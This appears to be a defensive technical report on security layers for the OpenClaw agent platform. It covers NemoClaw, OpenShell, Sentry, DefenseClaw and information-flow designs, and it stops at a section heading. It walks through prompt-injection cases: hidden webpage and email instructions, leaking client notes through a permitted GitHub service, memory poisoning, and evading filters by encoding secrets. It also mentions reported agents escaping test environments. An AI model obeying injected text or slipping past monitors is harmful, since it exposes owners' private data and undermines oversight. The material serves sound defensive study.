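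NVIDIA also says that agents need safety, capability and autonomy, and that earlier designs could reliably provide only two of them. OpenShell does not really remove this trade-off. A strict policy prevents some useful work, frequent approval prompts make the agent less autonomous, and a loose policy lets an attacker do more. But the owner can now choose among these trade-offs in a file that a separate program enforces.

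### Installing NemoClaw and building the sandbox

The owner runs a single installation command. A setup wizard then asks about the model provider, web search, messaging services and how much network access the agent should have. According to NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026), NemoClaw next follows a "blueprint" that creates the sandbox, applies the policy and connects the model.

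OpenClaw's own sandbox is off by default and leaves the gateway outside. NemoClaw puts all of OpenClaw, including the gateway, inside OpenShell's sandbox. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway should therefore control the sandbox, not the owner's everyday account. NemoClaw's setup also limits access to OpenClaw's control page to the owner's machine unless the owner explicitly allows remote access, which should prevent some of the accidental exposure that internet scans found.

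The sandbox relies on three Linux features. One of them, Landlock, restricts which files a program can open. Under NemoClaw's standard policy, the agent can write to its working folder, a temporary folder and a few device files that programs need. It can read system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc` but not change them. The policy gives it no access to the owner's personal folders, whereas an ordinary OpenClaw installation can reach most of the owner's files.

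NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes Landlock enforcement as "best-effort". This usually means that a sandbox still starts if the computer's version of Linux lacks some or all of Landlock, but with weaker file protection than the policy specifies.

The second feature, seccomp, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system. A program needs system calls to open files, start other programs and create network connections. The filter can refuse calls that are mainly useful for escaping a sandbox.

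Network namespaces give the sandbox its own network, so outbound traffic has to pass through OpenShell, which checks it against the policy. The agent also runs under a dedicated user account instead of the owner's.

These limits apply to every program in the sandbox, including scripts the model never read. Such a script could still damage files in the working folder, but it could not directly reach the owner's documents or a network address the attacker chose.

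### One request through a sample policy

The policy is an ordinary text file. Mintlify's *Network policies*, a spring copy of the documentation, divides it into four parts, covering the network, files, the user account and requests to the model. The network part is an egress policy, a list of the outside destinations the agent may contact.

The following example simplifies NemoClaw's standard policy and uses plainer field names than the real file:

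```yaml
files:
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]
  read_only: [/usr, /etc]
network:
  openclaw_docs:
    host: docs.openclaw.ai
    port: 443
    program: /usr/local/bin/openclaw
    allow: GET
```

GET is the type of web request browsers use to fetch a page, and POST is the usual type for sending data. The network rule therefore lets one program, OpenClaw, read one website over the standard encrypted port.

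Suppose the owner asks the agent to read a page of OpenClaw's documentation and save a summary. OpenClaw tries to fetch the page, and the request goes to OpenShell's supervisor, a program that runs outside the sandbox and checks outgoing requests.

The supervisor first identifies which program sent the request. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound network connections?* (2026) explains that OpenShell looks up the program's file and checks its digital fingerprint, so malware can't use OpenClaw's permissions just by taking its name. OpenShell also decrypts the connection so that it can detect not only which site the agent is contacting but also whether the agent is reading or sending data.

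The site, port, program and request type all match the rule, so OpenShell lets the request through. The agent receives the page and writes the summary in `/sandbox`, where it has write permission. If OpenClaw tried to send data to the same site, the request would fail because the rule allows only GET. A request for the same page from a different program would also fail.

Now suppose the page contains a hidden instruction to upload the owner's notes to `files.example.com`, and the model obeys it. OpenClaw tries to connect, but that site is not in the policy, so OpenShell blocks the connection and records the attempt. It then displays an approval prompt in a terminal window, showing the site, the port and the program's name, and the owner approves or denies the request.

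According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell blocks the connection before asking the owner to approve it, so the agent presumably has to try again after approval. Approval adds the site to the running policy for the rest of the session, which also allows further connections to that site. The documented prompt doesn't show the owner what the agent wants to send.

When a request is blocked, the agent can also propose a change to the policy. NVIDIA presents this as a way for agents to learn new skills while a person keeps the final say. But a manipulated agent could write a convincing proposal for the access its attacker needs.

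### What a new installation may contact

NemoClaw applies a baseline policy to every OpenClaw sandbox. By July 2026, NVIDIA's documentation listed five permitted destinations.

| Destination | Programs that may use it | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's model service (`integrate.api.nvidia.com`) | OpenClaw | Sending requests to models and listing the models available |
| ClawHub (`clawhub.ai`) | OpenClaw and Node.js, the software that runs it | Reading and sending |
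| OpenClaw's main site (`openclaw.ai`) | OpenClaw and Node.js | Reading and sending |
| OpenClaw's documentation (`docs.openclaw.ai`) | OpenClaw | Reading only |
| The npm software registry (`registry.npmjs.org`) | OpenClaw, for installing plug-ins | Reading only |

An owner who accepts the defaults gets a longer list than this. The setup wizard offers three levels of access, called Restricted, Balanced and Open, and preselects Balanced. Balanced adds broader access to npm, PyPI (Python packages), Hugging Face (AI models and data) and Homebrew (general software). It also adds a web search service if the owner has chosen one.

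The Restricted level adds no services by default, but setup may still suggest allowing a search or messaging service that the owner chose earlier. The Open level adds Slack, Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp, Outlook and several other services. At any level, the owner can add or remove individual services and choose whether the agent may only read from them or also send data. Setup also gives OpenClaw access to pricing information so that it can calculate what each session costs.

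NVIDIA has made the baseline stricter since the launch. In late April, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) listed Anthropic, GitHub and Telegram among the default destinations. By July, owners had to add those services themselves. This improved security because anyone can create a GitHub or Telegram account, so an attacker could have used either service to receive stolen files.

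ClawHub, the registry that hosted ClawHavoc, stayed on NemoClaw's network allowlist, so the network rules don't stop an owner from downloading a malicious skill from it. The skill would, however, run inside the sandbox.

These defaults suit a programming agent better than a personal assistant. A programming agent mostly contacts the same few sources, while an assistant may need a different website for every question. Unless the search service returns the text of each page, the assistant's owner has to approve each new site or loosen the policy.

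### The privacy router

Every request to a model contains the agent's context, which may include private messages and files. OpenShell's privacy router follows the owner's rules on cost and privacy to send each request either to a model on the owner's hardware or to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The agent therefore can't send private material to an outside model just because that model would do a better job.

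In NemoClaw, the agent sends each model request through OpenShell, which passes it to the model the owner has chosen. The agent doesn't contact outside model providers directly.

The router keeps information on the owner's hardware only if the owner has a local model good enough for the task. If the owner chooses a hosted model, the context still goes to that model's provider. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in local models because it sells the hardware people use to run large ones, but local models do reduce the number of companies that see the data.

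### Credentials and the log

OpenShell's gateway, which is separate from OpenClaw's, runs outside the sandbox and manages sandboxes and policies. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, NemoClaw keeps the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other model providers on the host and gives the agent only a reference to each key. OpenShell handles the real key when it passes a request to the provider, so a malicious skill that copies the agent's settings gets only the reference.

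Recent versions also give each new sandbox its own connection to a model provider. Sandboxes used to share one connection, and many older ones will keep sharing it until their owners recreate them or switch them over.

This protection covers only credentials that NemoClaw manages. An agent can still read a password that its owner saves in the working folder or pastes into the conversation. Ordinary malware could also search the host for the original keys, much as malware copied one victim's OpenClaw files in February.

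OpenShell logs what it allows and refuses. Each entry includes the destination, the program and the reason, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* (2026). The log stays with the OpenShell gateway, so a company that runs the gateway on its own servers doesn't have to send it elsewhere. OpenShell also keeps earlier versions of each sandbox's policy, which would help an investigator work out what an agent was allowed to do on a particular day.

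The log could make some prompt injections easier to recognise afterwards. Repeated attempts to reach an unknown site would be a useful clue, but an upload to a permitted site would look like normal activity.

Owners should also check that OpenShell's structured audit log is on. NemoClaw version 0.0.135 reports when certain checks try to enable the log, which suggests that it can be off until then. Owners can also prevent NemoClaw from changing the setting.

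### Sentry and the Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a hardware-based monitor called Sentry. NVIDIA (2026) attributed the timing to reports from several AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits.

OpenShell's checks run outside the agent but usually on the same computer. If an agent escaped the sandbox and took control of the operating system, it might be able to interfere with OpenShell. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and memory. In NVIDIA's design, the server can reach the AI model only through this card.

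NVIDIA (2026) describes two main parts of Sentry. DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with a set of rules. DOCA Argus reads the server's memory from the card to see which programs are running, without trusting what the server reports about itself. Sentry can then compare those programs with fingerprints of the software the company has approved.

Besides enforcing fixed rules, Sentry uses AI models to classify the agent's messages and detect when its behaviour has drifted from its task. Some of these checks can run while a message is in transit, and others can run separately to avoid slowing the agent down.

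NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. Cutting the agent's connection to the model is an effective way to stop it from choosing new actions, but would not by itself stop a program the agent had already started, such as a script deleting files.

One of the platform's five principles links an agent's authority to how much of its reasoning people can see. Another makes AI companies, hardware makers and the businesses that use agents share responsibility for safety. Both principles are less concrete than the technical controls, since a company still has to decide how much visibility is enough.

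Sentry is optional, and its hardware is meant for data centres. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop or a Mac mini can use OpenShell but has no practical way to add Sentry.

In October, NVIDIA expanded the design into the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a plan for whole data-centre systems. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) lists NVIDIA's processors, BlueField cards and security software among its components. Much of NVIDIA's case for the architecture is about speed. According to NVIDIA (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's Vera processor as on a leading conventional one. Faster starts could make it cheaper to isolate every agent, but they are not evidence that the isolation works better.

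### What had shipped by December 2026

Before the autumn, NVIDIA described OpenShell as an early preview. *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that version 0.1.0 came out with the September announcement. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that NVIDIA now calls the software broadly available and that companies can extend it to computers with Arm and Intel processors.

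According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, the OpenShell gateway has required some form of authentication to start since version 0.1.6, released on 27 October. This fix is important because the gateway controls the policies, so anyone who could reach an unprotected gateway might have been able to loosen an agent's restrictions. The same release lets owners suspend a sandbox and resume it later.

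Version 0.1.7, released on 3 November, changed the audit log format and updated some of OpenShell's dependencies. Companies whose monitoring tools read only the older format have to update those tools, or they may no longer see what OpenShell blocks. The release also lets sandboxed agents send detailed activity records to a collection system that the owner runs.

OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal verification to check that a policy stays within a limit set by the organisation. For example, if a company forbids all agents from sending data to outside file-sharing sites, the prover could reject a team's policy that allows it, even if the permission results from several rules combined.

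This addresses part of the IBM researchers' complaint about OpenClaw's complicated permissions. The prover compares a policy with the organisation's limit, so it can't show whether the limit itself is sensible or what the agent will do with its permissions.

NVIDIA is switching to Cedar, an open policy language, for writing OpenShell policies. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that the project chose Cedar partly because a computer can always determine whether one Cedar policy permits something that another forbids. A policy prover needs to make this comparison.

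Raman lists rules that take time into account as future work. These would be valuable because an agent's network permissions could then depend on what it had already read. For instance, a rule could let an agent contact outside sites until it opened a private file, then block further uploads.

It is less clear how much of Sentry outsiders can use. Mascellino reports that the platform's software, including OpenShell, was available at the September launch. But when NVIDIA described Sentry in October, it directed developers to experiment with this kind of monitoring using DOCA, the collection of tools Sentry runs on. NemoClaw remains in early preview, although NVIDIA updates it often.

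NVIDIA has also given up some control of OpenShell. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation accepted it as a Sandbox project on 10 November (CNCF, 2026). "Sandbox" is the foundation's name for its earliest-stage projects and does not certify that the software is secure. Barkley (2026) says in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the organisations building OpenShell into their products will now govern it. Rivals may be more willing to adopt and inspect a project that NVIDIA doesn't control alone.

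On 1 December, NVIDIA named IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow and Nous Research, which makes Hermes Agent, among the companies that had adopted OpenShell. The announcement is good evidence of commercial interest. An adopter may be running one trial or thousands of agents, so the list is a poor measure of how many agents OpenShell restricts.

### DefenseClaw and the inspection of content

OpenShell's network rules check whether an agent is sending data to a permitted site, but not whether that data should go there. Cisco's DefenseClaw is meant to check the content. Cisco released it as free, open-source software in spring 2026 and presented it as the tool that would manage block lists and raise alerts around OpenShell's sandbox.

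DefenseClaw starts checking add-ons before they run. When an owner uses its command-line tool to install a skill, a plug-in or an MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard), scanners examine the files for dangerous code or instructions without running them. Cisco (2026) calls this static analysis. Owners can also scan add-ons they installed earlier.

According to Cisco, the policy sets actions, such as quarantining, disabling or blocking a skill, based on how serious the finding is. An owner can test how the policy would treat a particular skill before applying the policy, and can change it without restarting the software.

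A scan might have caught the ClawHavoc skills, but ClawHub's scanners disagree with each other, which shows how hard it is to catch such skills consistently. A second scanner helps most when it finds problems the registry's own scanners miss.

While the agent works, DefenseClaw also checks each prompt before the model receives it, using a guardrail that sits between OpenClaw and the model provider. Cisco says the guardrail looks for prompt injection, unsafe requests and sensitive information. In the earlier example, it could flag the hidden instruction to upload the owner's notes before the model could follow it.

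DefenseClaw also checks the model's tool calls. When the model requests one, a plug-in inside OpenClaw passes the request to DefenseClaw before the tool runs. DefenseClaw can then look for suspicious behavior, such as an attempt to read a stored password, and may stop an attack that the prompt check missed.

DefenseClaw is less independent of OpenClaw than OpenShell is. Its decision-making component runs separately, but DefenseClaw relies on a plug-in inside OpenClaw to intercept tool calls. An attacker who gained control of OpenClaw might be able to disable the plug-in. Running OpenClaw inside OpenShell would still limit the files and sites that the attacker could reach.

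DefenseClaw has three modes, in which it observes and records, acts on what it finds, or asks a person about cases that need a decision. Cisco encourages owners to observe first and enforce later. This is sensible, because an inspection tool can flag ordinary work as an attack, and owners who see too many false alarms may switch it off. But during the observation period, DefenseClaw records attacks without preventing them.

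The guardrail is also optional at installation. Cisco's *Quick Start* turns it on by adding an option to the setup command, which also creates an audit database and default policies. An owner who omits the option and uses only the scanners has no protection against an instruction that arrives later in an email.

By May, DefenseClaw could connect to nine agent products, including OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Cisco says the software cannot prove that an agent or skill is free of risk.

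### Integrations with other companies' products

Other large vendors are mostly connecting OpenShell to products their customers already use. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Red Hat have each published templates for running it with their own products. LeMagIT welcomes the use of familiar components but warns that NVIDIA's full design looks expensive and takes a lot of work to manage.

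NVIDIA's documentation includes setup instructions for OpenShift, Red Hat's system for running software across many servers. It also has a tutorial for Microsoft Graph, the service programs use to access Microsoft email, calendars and files. The Graph connection may be especially useful for office assistants, which need that access.

Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, so people can review an agent's activity and approve or reject its requests for more access in a chat window. Most office workers would find this easier than using a terminal, but it might also lead them to approve requests with less thought.

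### The products compared

None of these products is switched on in an ordinary OpenClaw installation. The table lists each product's default settings after the owner installs it.

| Product | What it checks | Where it runs | On by default after installation | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Access to files, system calls, network destinations and credentials | Outside the agent's sandbox, usually on the same computer | Yes, with little outside access at first | Version 0.1.7 in November 2026; early-stage CNCF project |
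| NemoClaw | The same things, using ready-made policies | Sets up OpenShell on the owner's computer or server | Yes, with the Balanced level of network access preselected | Early preview since March 2026 |
| Sentry | Traffic between agents, models and tools; programs in the server's memory | On a BlueField-4 network card | No; an optional part of the platform that needs its own hardware | Announced in September 2026; public availability unclear |
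| DefenseClaw | Add-ons before installation; prompts and tool calls at run time | In a separate program, with a plug-in inside OpenClaw | Partly; the prompt guardrail needs a setup option | Available on GitHub since spring 2026 |

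## What a guardrail layer can and cannot stop by design

A sandbox with an egress policy has no record of what the owner wanted, so it can't distinguish a useful action from a harmful one when both use the same permission. The table below applies this limit to the five routes to harm, assuming a correctly configured sandbox like OpenShell's, with no flaws of its own and no added content inspection.

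| Route to harm | What the layer blocks | What it limits | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the platform's code | Access to the owner's personal files and everyday account | Damage from a hijacked gateway | The flaw itself, and orders from a stranger whom the platform mistakes for the owner |
| Exposed or misconfigured installations | Nothing at the point of entry | What an intruder can do through the agent | Weak passwords, open ports and agents shared by people who don't trust each other |
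| Malicious skills | Reading files outside the sandbox and contacting unlisted servers | Damage to the working folder and connected accounts | Malware that the owner runs by hand |
| Prompt injection | Uploads to unlisted servers | The private data within the agent's reach | Harmful use of permitted services |
| The agent's own mistakes | Deleting files outside the sandbox | Loss of files in the working folder | Mistakes in email and other permitted accounts |

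### Why the protection varies by route

A sandbox does not fix vulnerabilities in the platform it contains. A stranger who took a permitted person's display name on Nextcloud could also have given orders to a sandboxed agent, because the sandbox's policy has to allow the chat service. In the malicious-link attack, the access token leaked from the owner's browser, which runs outside the sandbox. But the attacker would gain much less under NemoClaw, because the gateway they took over would have no access to the owner's personal folders.

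An egress policy covers only outgoing traffic, so it doesn't stop a stranger from connecting from outside. NemoClaw does keep OpenClaw's control page local, but any installer could set the same sensible default. Shared agents are harder to secure because OpenShell can identify the program that made a request but not the colleague who asked for it. A company could give each person a separate sandbox, but it would have to run more agents and give up their shared memory.

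Whether a guardrail layer stops a malicious skill depends on who runs the malware. Most ClawHavoc skills persuaded owners to paste a command into their own terminal, where no agent sandbox applies. A guardrail layer would probably have stopped the fake weather tool that sent OpenClaw's keys to an outside address, because the tool's server would not have been on the list of allowed addresses. A malicious calendar skill with permission to use the calendar could still delete appointments.

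Prompt injection can also do harm without sending data to an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) lists hijacked browser sessions among the threats to the platform. If the owner has logged the agent's browser in to an online shop, an injected instruction could make the agent place an order there while connecting only to permitted sites.

A sandbox would not have made Summer Yue's inbox safer, because her agent needed access to the mail it deleted. It would help more with files. The developer who lost a 700 GB home directory would have kept most of it if a sandbox had limited the agent's writes to one project folder.

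### An injected email and a permitted service

Suppose an assistant running in NemoClaw can use Outlook and GitHub. Each morning it reads the owner's new email and posts the tasks it finds as issues (to-do items) in a GitHub project. One email contains hidden instructions to copy the owner's client notes into an issue in a different, public project.

A strong model will often refuse to carry out an attack. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, which succeeded at rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid the action from the user, so the rate of harmful actions may have been higher.

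If the model complies, the agent reads the notes from its working folder and sends them to GitHub. OpenShell checks the program, the site, the port and the type of request. All four match the legitimate posts, so the request goes through and the log shows another GitHub issue. The attacker then reads the notes in the public project.

The check passes because it covers where the data is going, not why. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that each allowed destination is a possible route for stealing data. The Telegram and Slack settings carry a similar risk because the agent can post to any chat or channel its token can reach.

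An allowlist forces an attacker to find a usable service on it. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that an allowlist stopped every upload to domains that clearly belonged to an outside attacker. Legitimate sites remained a problem because an attacker may compromise one or find one that redirects requests elsewhere.

A guardrail layer may also permit services the owner doesn't expect. NemoClaw's preselected Balanced level includes the npm software registry, and NVIDIA says that, for compatibility, OpenShell does not inspect the type or content of requests under the npm setting. A malicious script could in principle publish stolen files there as a package under the attacker's account. The equivalent setting for Python packages blocks publishing.

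NemoClaw now also has a Personal level, which lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address on the two standard web ports without further approval. This suits an assistant that browses freely, but it removes most of the protection against uploads. The attacker in the GitHub example could upload the data to almost any other address instead.

### What narrower permissions would change

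The owner could allow posts only to the team's own project. GitHub includes the project's name in the address of each request, so OpenShell can enforce this rule. The upload to the attacker's project would then fail. But the owner would have to edit the policy for every new project, and the notes could still leak if the attacker can read the team's project.

Owners who write such rules also need to turn on enforcement. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell by default logs violations of rules about request types and paths but still forwards the traffic. This default helps owners find mistakes in their rules, but if they forget to change it, OpenShell will log the theft without blocking it.

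Read-only access to GitHub would block the upload completely, but it would also block the task list the owner wanted. An approval prompt for each post would keep the task list and could stop the upload, but only if the prompt showed the text and the owner read it every morning. Approving a destination instead of each post is riskier because OpenShell keeps the approval, even across restarts, until the owner destroys the sandbox.

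Another option is to divide the work between two agents. OpenClaw recommends having a reader agent with few or no tools summarize untrusted mail for the main agent. The reader can't post the notes itself, but its summary might repeat the attacker's instruction. The owner also has to restrict messages between agents, because OpenClaw allows them by default.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a similar case, in which a coding agent had to upload a status report and was given an injected instruction to include a secret. With the network closed, none of the 14 attack runs in their pilot caused harm, but two of the eight legitimate runs failed because they required an upload. When a program outside the sandbox delivered requests to the approved service, all eight legitimate runs worked, but the secret leaked in two attack runs. Singh and Srinivasa built that program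 themselves and did not claim a flaw in OpenShell, which they used later in the study.

They then tried a content filter that refused any request containing a complete line from the secrets file, and it stopped both leaks. But in a larger set of tasks, one attack evaded the filter by sending the secret value without its label, and in a separate test another evaded it by encoding the file. *The Framing Gap* (2026) also concludes that content filters can be evaded, because a model can encode a secret in more ways than a filter can recognise.

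The strictest rule that Singh and Srinivasa tested allowed only a fixed public message. It blocked both attack runs but rejected both legitimate reports because of how the reports represented a line break. A corrected version allowed the reports and still blocked the attacks. The study is small and used one model, but its result makes sense because a routine status report can be a fixed message. Nobody can list in advance every task an assistant might find in an inbox, so this kind of rule doesn't extend to that work.

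### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is labeled untrusted.

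In the GitHub example, the client notes would be labeled secret and the email untrusted. The agent's issue would inherit both labels, and a rule against sending secret data to a public project would block it. Encoding the notes would not help the attacker, because the label depends on where the text came from. *Parallax* (2026) uses labels to catch a leak spread over several harmless-looking steps, such as reading a password file, building a web address from its contents and then visiting that address.

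Labels that persist between sessions could also catch delayed attacks. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes an email, disguised as a notice from an IT department, saying that all outgoing mail must be copied to an archive address. OpenClaw saved this claim to its memory. In a later session, the owner asked it to send a colleague an update, and following the saved note would have meant sending a hidden copy to the attacker. A network rule would allow this if it checked only the connection to the mail service. A label would show that the attacker's address came from an untrusted email.

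But the assistant's legitimate work breaks the same rules. The morning's tasks also come from private email, so they inherit its secret label, and a strict policy would block them from GitHub too. The owner needs an exception that allows short task descriptions through but not the notes, which brings back the problem of judging content. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists safe rules for relaxing labels as an open problem and adds that existing tracking methods can slow agents considerably.

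The labels spread quickly through a language model because any part of its context may influence any part of its answer. Once the model has read one secret file, a cautious system must treat everything it writes afterwards as secret. The time-dependent rules that OpenShell's developers have listed as future work could have the same effect. If opening a private file blocked all later uploads, the assistant might be unable to post anything once it had read the inbox.

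Tracking can be built into the operating system instead of the agent platform. *AOHP* (2026) does this in a modified version of Android running an OpenClaw agent. The agent works with references to private data, and the operating system controls when the data itself may leave. This is a kind of guardrail layer, but it must be more closely connected to the agent's data than a sandbox that only checks files and network requests.

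### Separating instructions from data

Some designs prevent untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. The best known is the dual-LLM pattern, which splits the agent into two models, a planner and a quarantined model. The programmer Simon Willison proposed it in 2023, and the research system CaMeL builds on it.

The planner reads only the owner's request and writes a plan. In the example, the plan would be to fetch the new email, extract the tasks and post them to the team's project. The quarantined model, which has no tools, then reads the email and returns the tasks, and the planner passes them on without reading them. The hidden instruction can therefore corrupt the list of tasks, but it can't add a step that opens the client notes or change the project where the tasks go.

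This is a stronger guarantee than a well-trained model offers, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls the property control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which actions run, in what order and under what conditions, so an attacker can't add actions by rewording an injection.

Even when the plan is fixed, its data needs protection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model drafts a reply with access to private notes. An injection makes the model quote the notes, and the plan sends the reply unchanged. Labelling the data and checking the labels stops this leak. But if the plan chooses between two actions based on the model's answer, the injection can make that choice depend on the notes. An attacker who sees which action the agent took then learns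 something about the notes, even though no labelled text left the system.

Separation makes the agent somewhat less flexible. If an owner says "deal with the requests in my inbox", the steps depend on emails that the planner is not allowed to read. *SPA* (2026) points out that the planner must choose its tool calls before their results exist. A person would read the first email and then decide what to do next, and OpenClaw works the same way.

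The loss of usefulness seems acceptable for many ordinary tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that an email assistant rarely needs to take new instructions from the messages it reads, so a fixed plan should cover most uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents the FIDES system, reports a modest loss on a standard set of agent tasks. Singh and Srinivasa cite a result in which an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of such tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. OpenClaw appeals to users partly because it handles open-ended requests, so they might lose more than these tests suggest.

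### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a position paper from May, argue that developers keep adding defences without first defining what a secure agent is. They compare an agent to a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the owner's intent. They propose four properties that must all hold:

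- **Instruction integrity:** every action results from an instruction by an authenticated user, or from content that the user chose to trust, such as a recipe to follow.
- **Data flow integrity:** data goes only where its origin permits, and the marks recording that origin persist across sessions.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant manipulation in the material the agent reads does not change its decisions.
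- **Tool integrity:** each skill, plug-in or script does only what it declares.

Judgment integrity covers attacks that contain no command. For example, an agent might give a research paper a better review because the text claims the paper is the best in its field. The researchers require the agent to make the same decision with and without added text that should not affect the correct answer, which they write as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d). Here q is the user's request, d is the material to judge, δ is the added text, and J is the agent's decision.

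The researchers rated existing defences by reading their designs. A "full" rating means the defence provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could get around. IronClaw is a separate assistant that runs tools in isolated containers. SeClaw and SecureClaw combine skill audits with rules and monitoring. SafeClaw-R checks actions before they run, and PromptArmor uses a model to find and remove injected text.

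| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SeClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| PromptArmor | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |

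NemoClaw gets partial credit for tool integrity because its sandbox restricts what a malicious skill can reach, though the skill can still misuse anything the sandbox permits. It gets no credit for the other three because it does not separate instructions from data, track information between tool calls or protect the model's reasoning. CaMeL scores highest on instructions and data flow but assumes tools are trustworthy, and ClawHavoc showed that this assumption is unsafe on OpenClaw.

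The ratings are a poor guide to which product is safest. SeClaw has a partial rating in every column, yet Qu and colleagues call its coverage broad but shallow. A sandbox that reliably blocks unlisted servers may prevent more theft than four filters that an attacker can fool. NemoClaw's "none" for data flow also seems harsh. The researchers' own example of a data flow guarantee is a list of permitted email recipients, and an egress policy similarly limits which websites an agent can reach.

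Combining CaMeL with NemoClaw appears to cover three of the four columns, but CaMeL's labels are only as reliable as the tools it trusts. A malicious skill could return private data and present it as harmless. The sandbox would limit what that skill could read, but it wouldn't correct the label. This supports the researchers' argument that several partial defences don't necessarily make a complete one.

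No defence in the table fully protects judgment, because an agent can't review a paper or compare products without letting the text influence it. A complete solution may be a long way off. The framework covers only attacks, so even an agent with all four properties might misunderstand its owner and accidentally delete an inbox.

### Building security in or adding it outside

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that developers should treat agent security as a software design problem instead of patching flaws one by one. It matches four classes of risk to four principles. Giving the agent only the access its current task needs limits prompt injection and mistakes. Isolation limits ordinary software flaws, and control over who may publish and change extensions reduces the risk from malicious skills. Detailed logs help investigators work out which of these went wrong.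 The framework is sensible, but the paper reports no experiments to support it.

Several of these measures are hard to add from outside the platform. A sandbox can't detect that the agent's current task is to summarise email, so it can't withdraw access to GitHub until the task is done. The platform can limit tools to suit the task. In a read-only session, for example, OpenClaw doesn't offer the model its file-editing tools. Separating the planner from untrusted text also requires changing how the platform builds the model's context, which a layer that runs agents unmodified cannot do.

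OpenClaw's maintainers say that most agent platforms keep passwords, chat connections and command execution in one process, and that running that process in a virtual machine doesn't separate them. OpenClaw can instead keep credentials at the gateway and run commands elsewhere, including on a temporary cloud machine whose access expires after ten minutes. An attacker who took over that machine would find no long-term passwords.

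This helps owners who configure it, but the maintainers overstate the benefit when they write that a fully compromised agent context "holds nothing worth exfiltrating". That may be true of passwords, but the context can also contain the owner's email and client notes, which the attacker wanted in the GitHub example.

The main argument for an outside layer, which NVIDIA made when it launched OpenShell, is that even a compromised agent can't override limits enforced outside it. An outside layer also lets a company apply one policy to several agents, including commercial products whose code it can't change.

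A flaw in OpenClaw shows why limits outside the agent are useful. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, developers maintained the platform's list of forbidden settings changes by hand and did not keep it up to date with new settings, so a manipulated model could make unsafe changes. An agent inside OpenShell could make the same changes to OpenClaw but still could not open a blocked file or contact an unlisted server.

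The two designs leave different gaps. OpenClaw runs plug-ins inside the gateway without a sandbox, so a malicious plug-in runs alongside the credentials. NemoClaw puts the gateway inside the sandbox, which confines a malicious plug-in, but NVIDIA acknowledges that the gateway and the agent then share a user account. A compromised agent could therefore interfere with the gateway or imitate it.

The projects are less opposed than they appear from their arguments, since OpenClaw can already use OpenShell to run commands while its gateway stays outside. An owner could in principle put the gateway in a second sandbox with its own policy, which would address both gaps but would take more work to set up and maintain. Even then, the assistant in the GitHub example could post the client notes, because it would still have permission to read them and to write to GitHub.

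## Tests of guardrail layers and flaws found in them

Measuring what a guardrail layer adds requires running the same attacks on the same platform with the layer on and off. Wang, Gao and colleagues measured rates from 16.1% to 55.1% in April, but only on products without an added layer, so their results don't show a layer's effect. A few teams have since run the on-off comparison or something close to it. Most tested defences they had built themselves, and outside tests of the large vendors' products are rare.

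### A human-approval layer for OpenClaw

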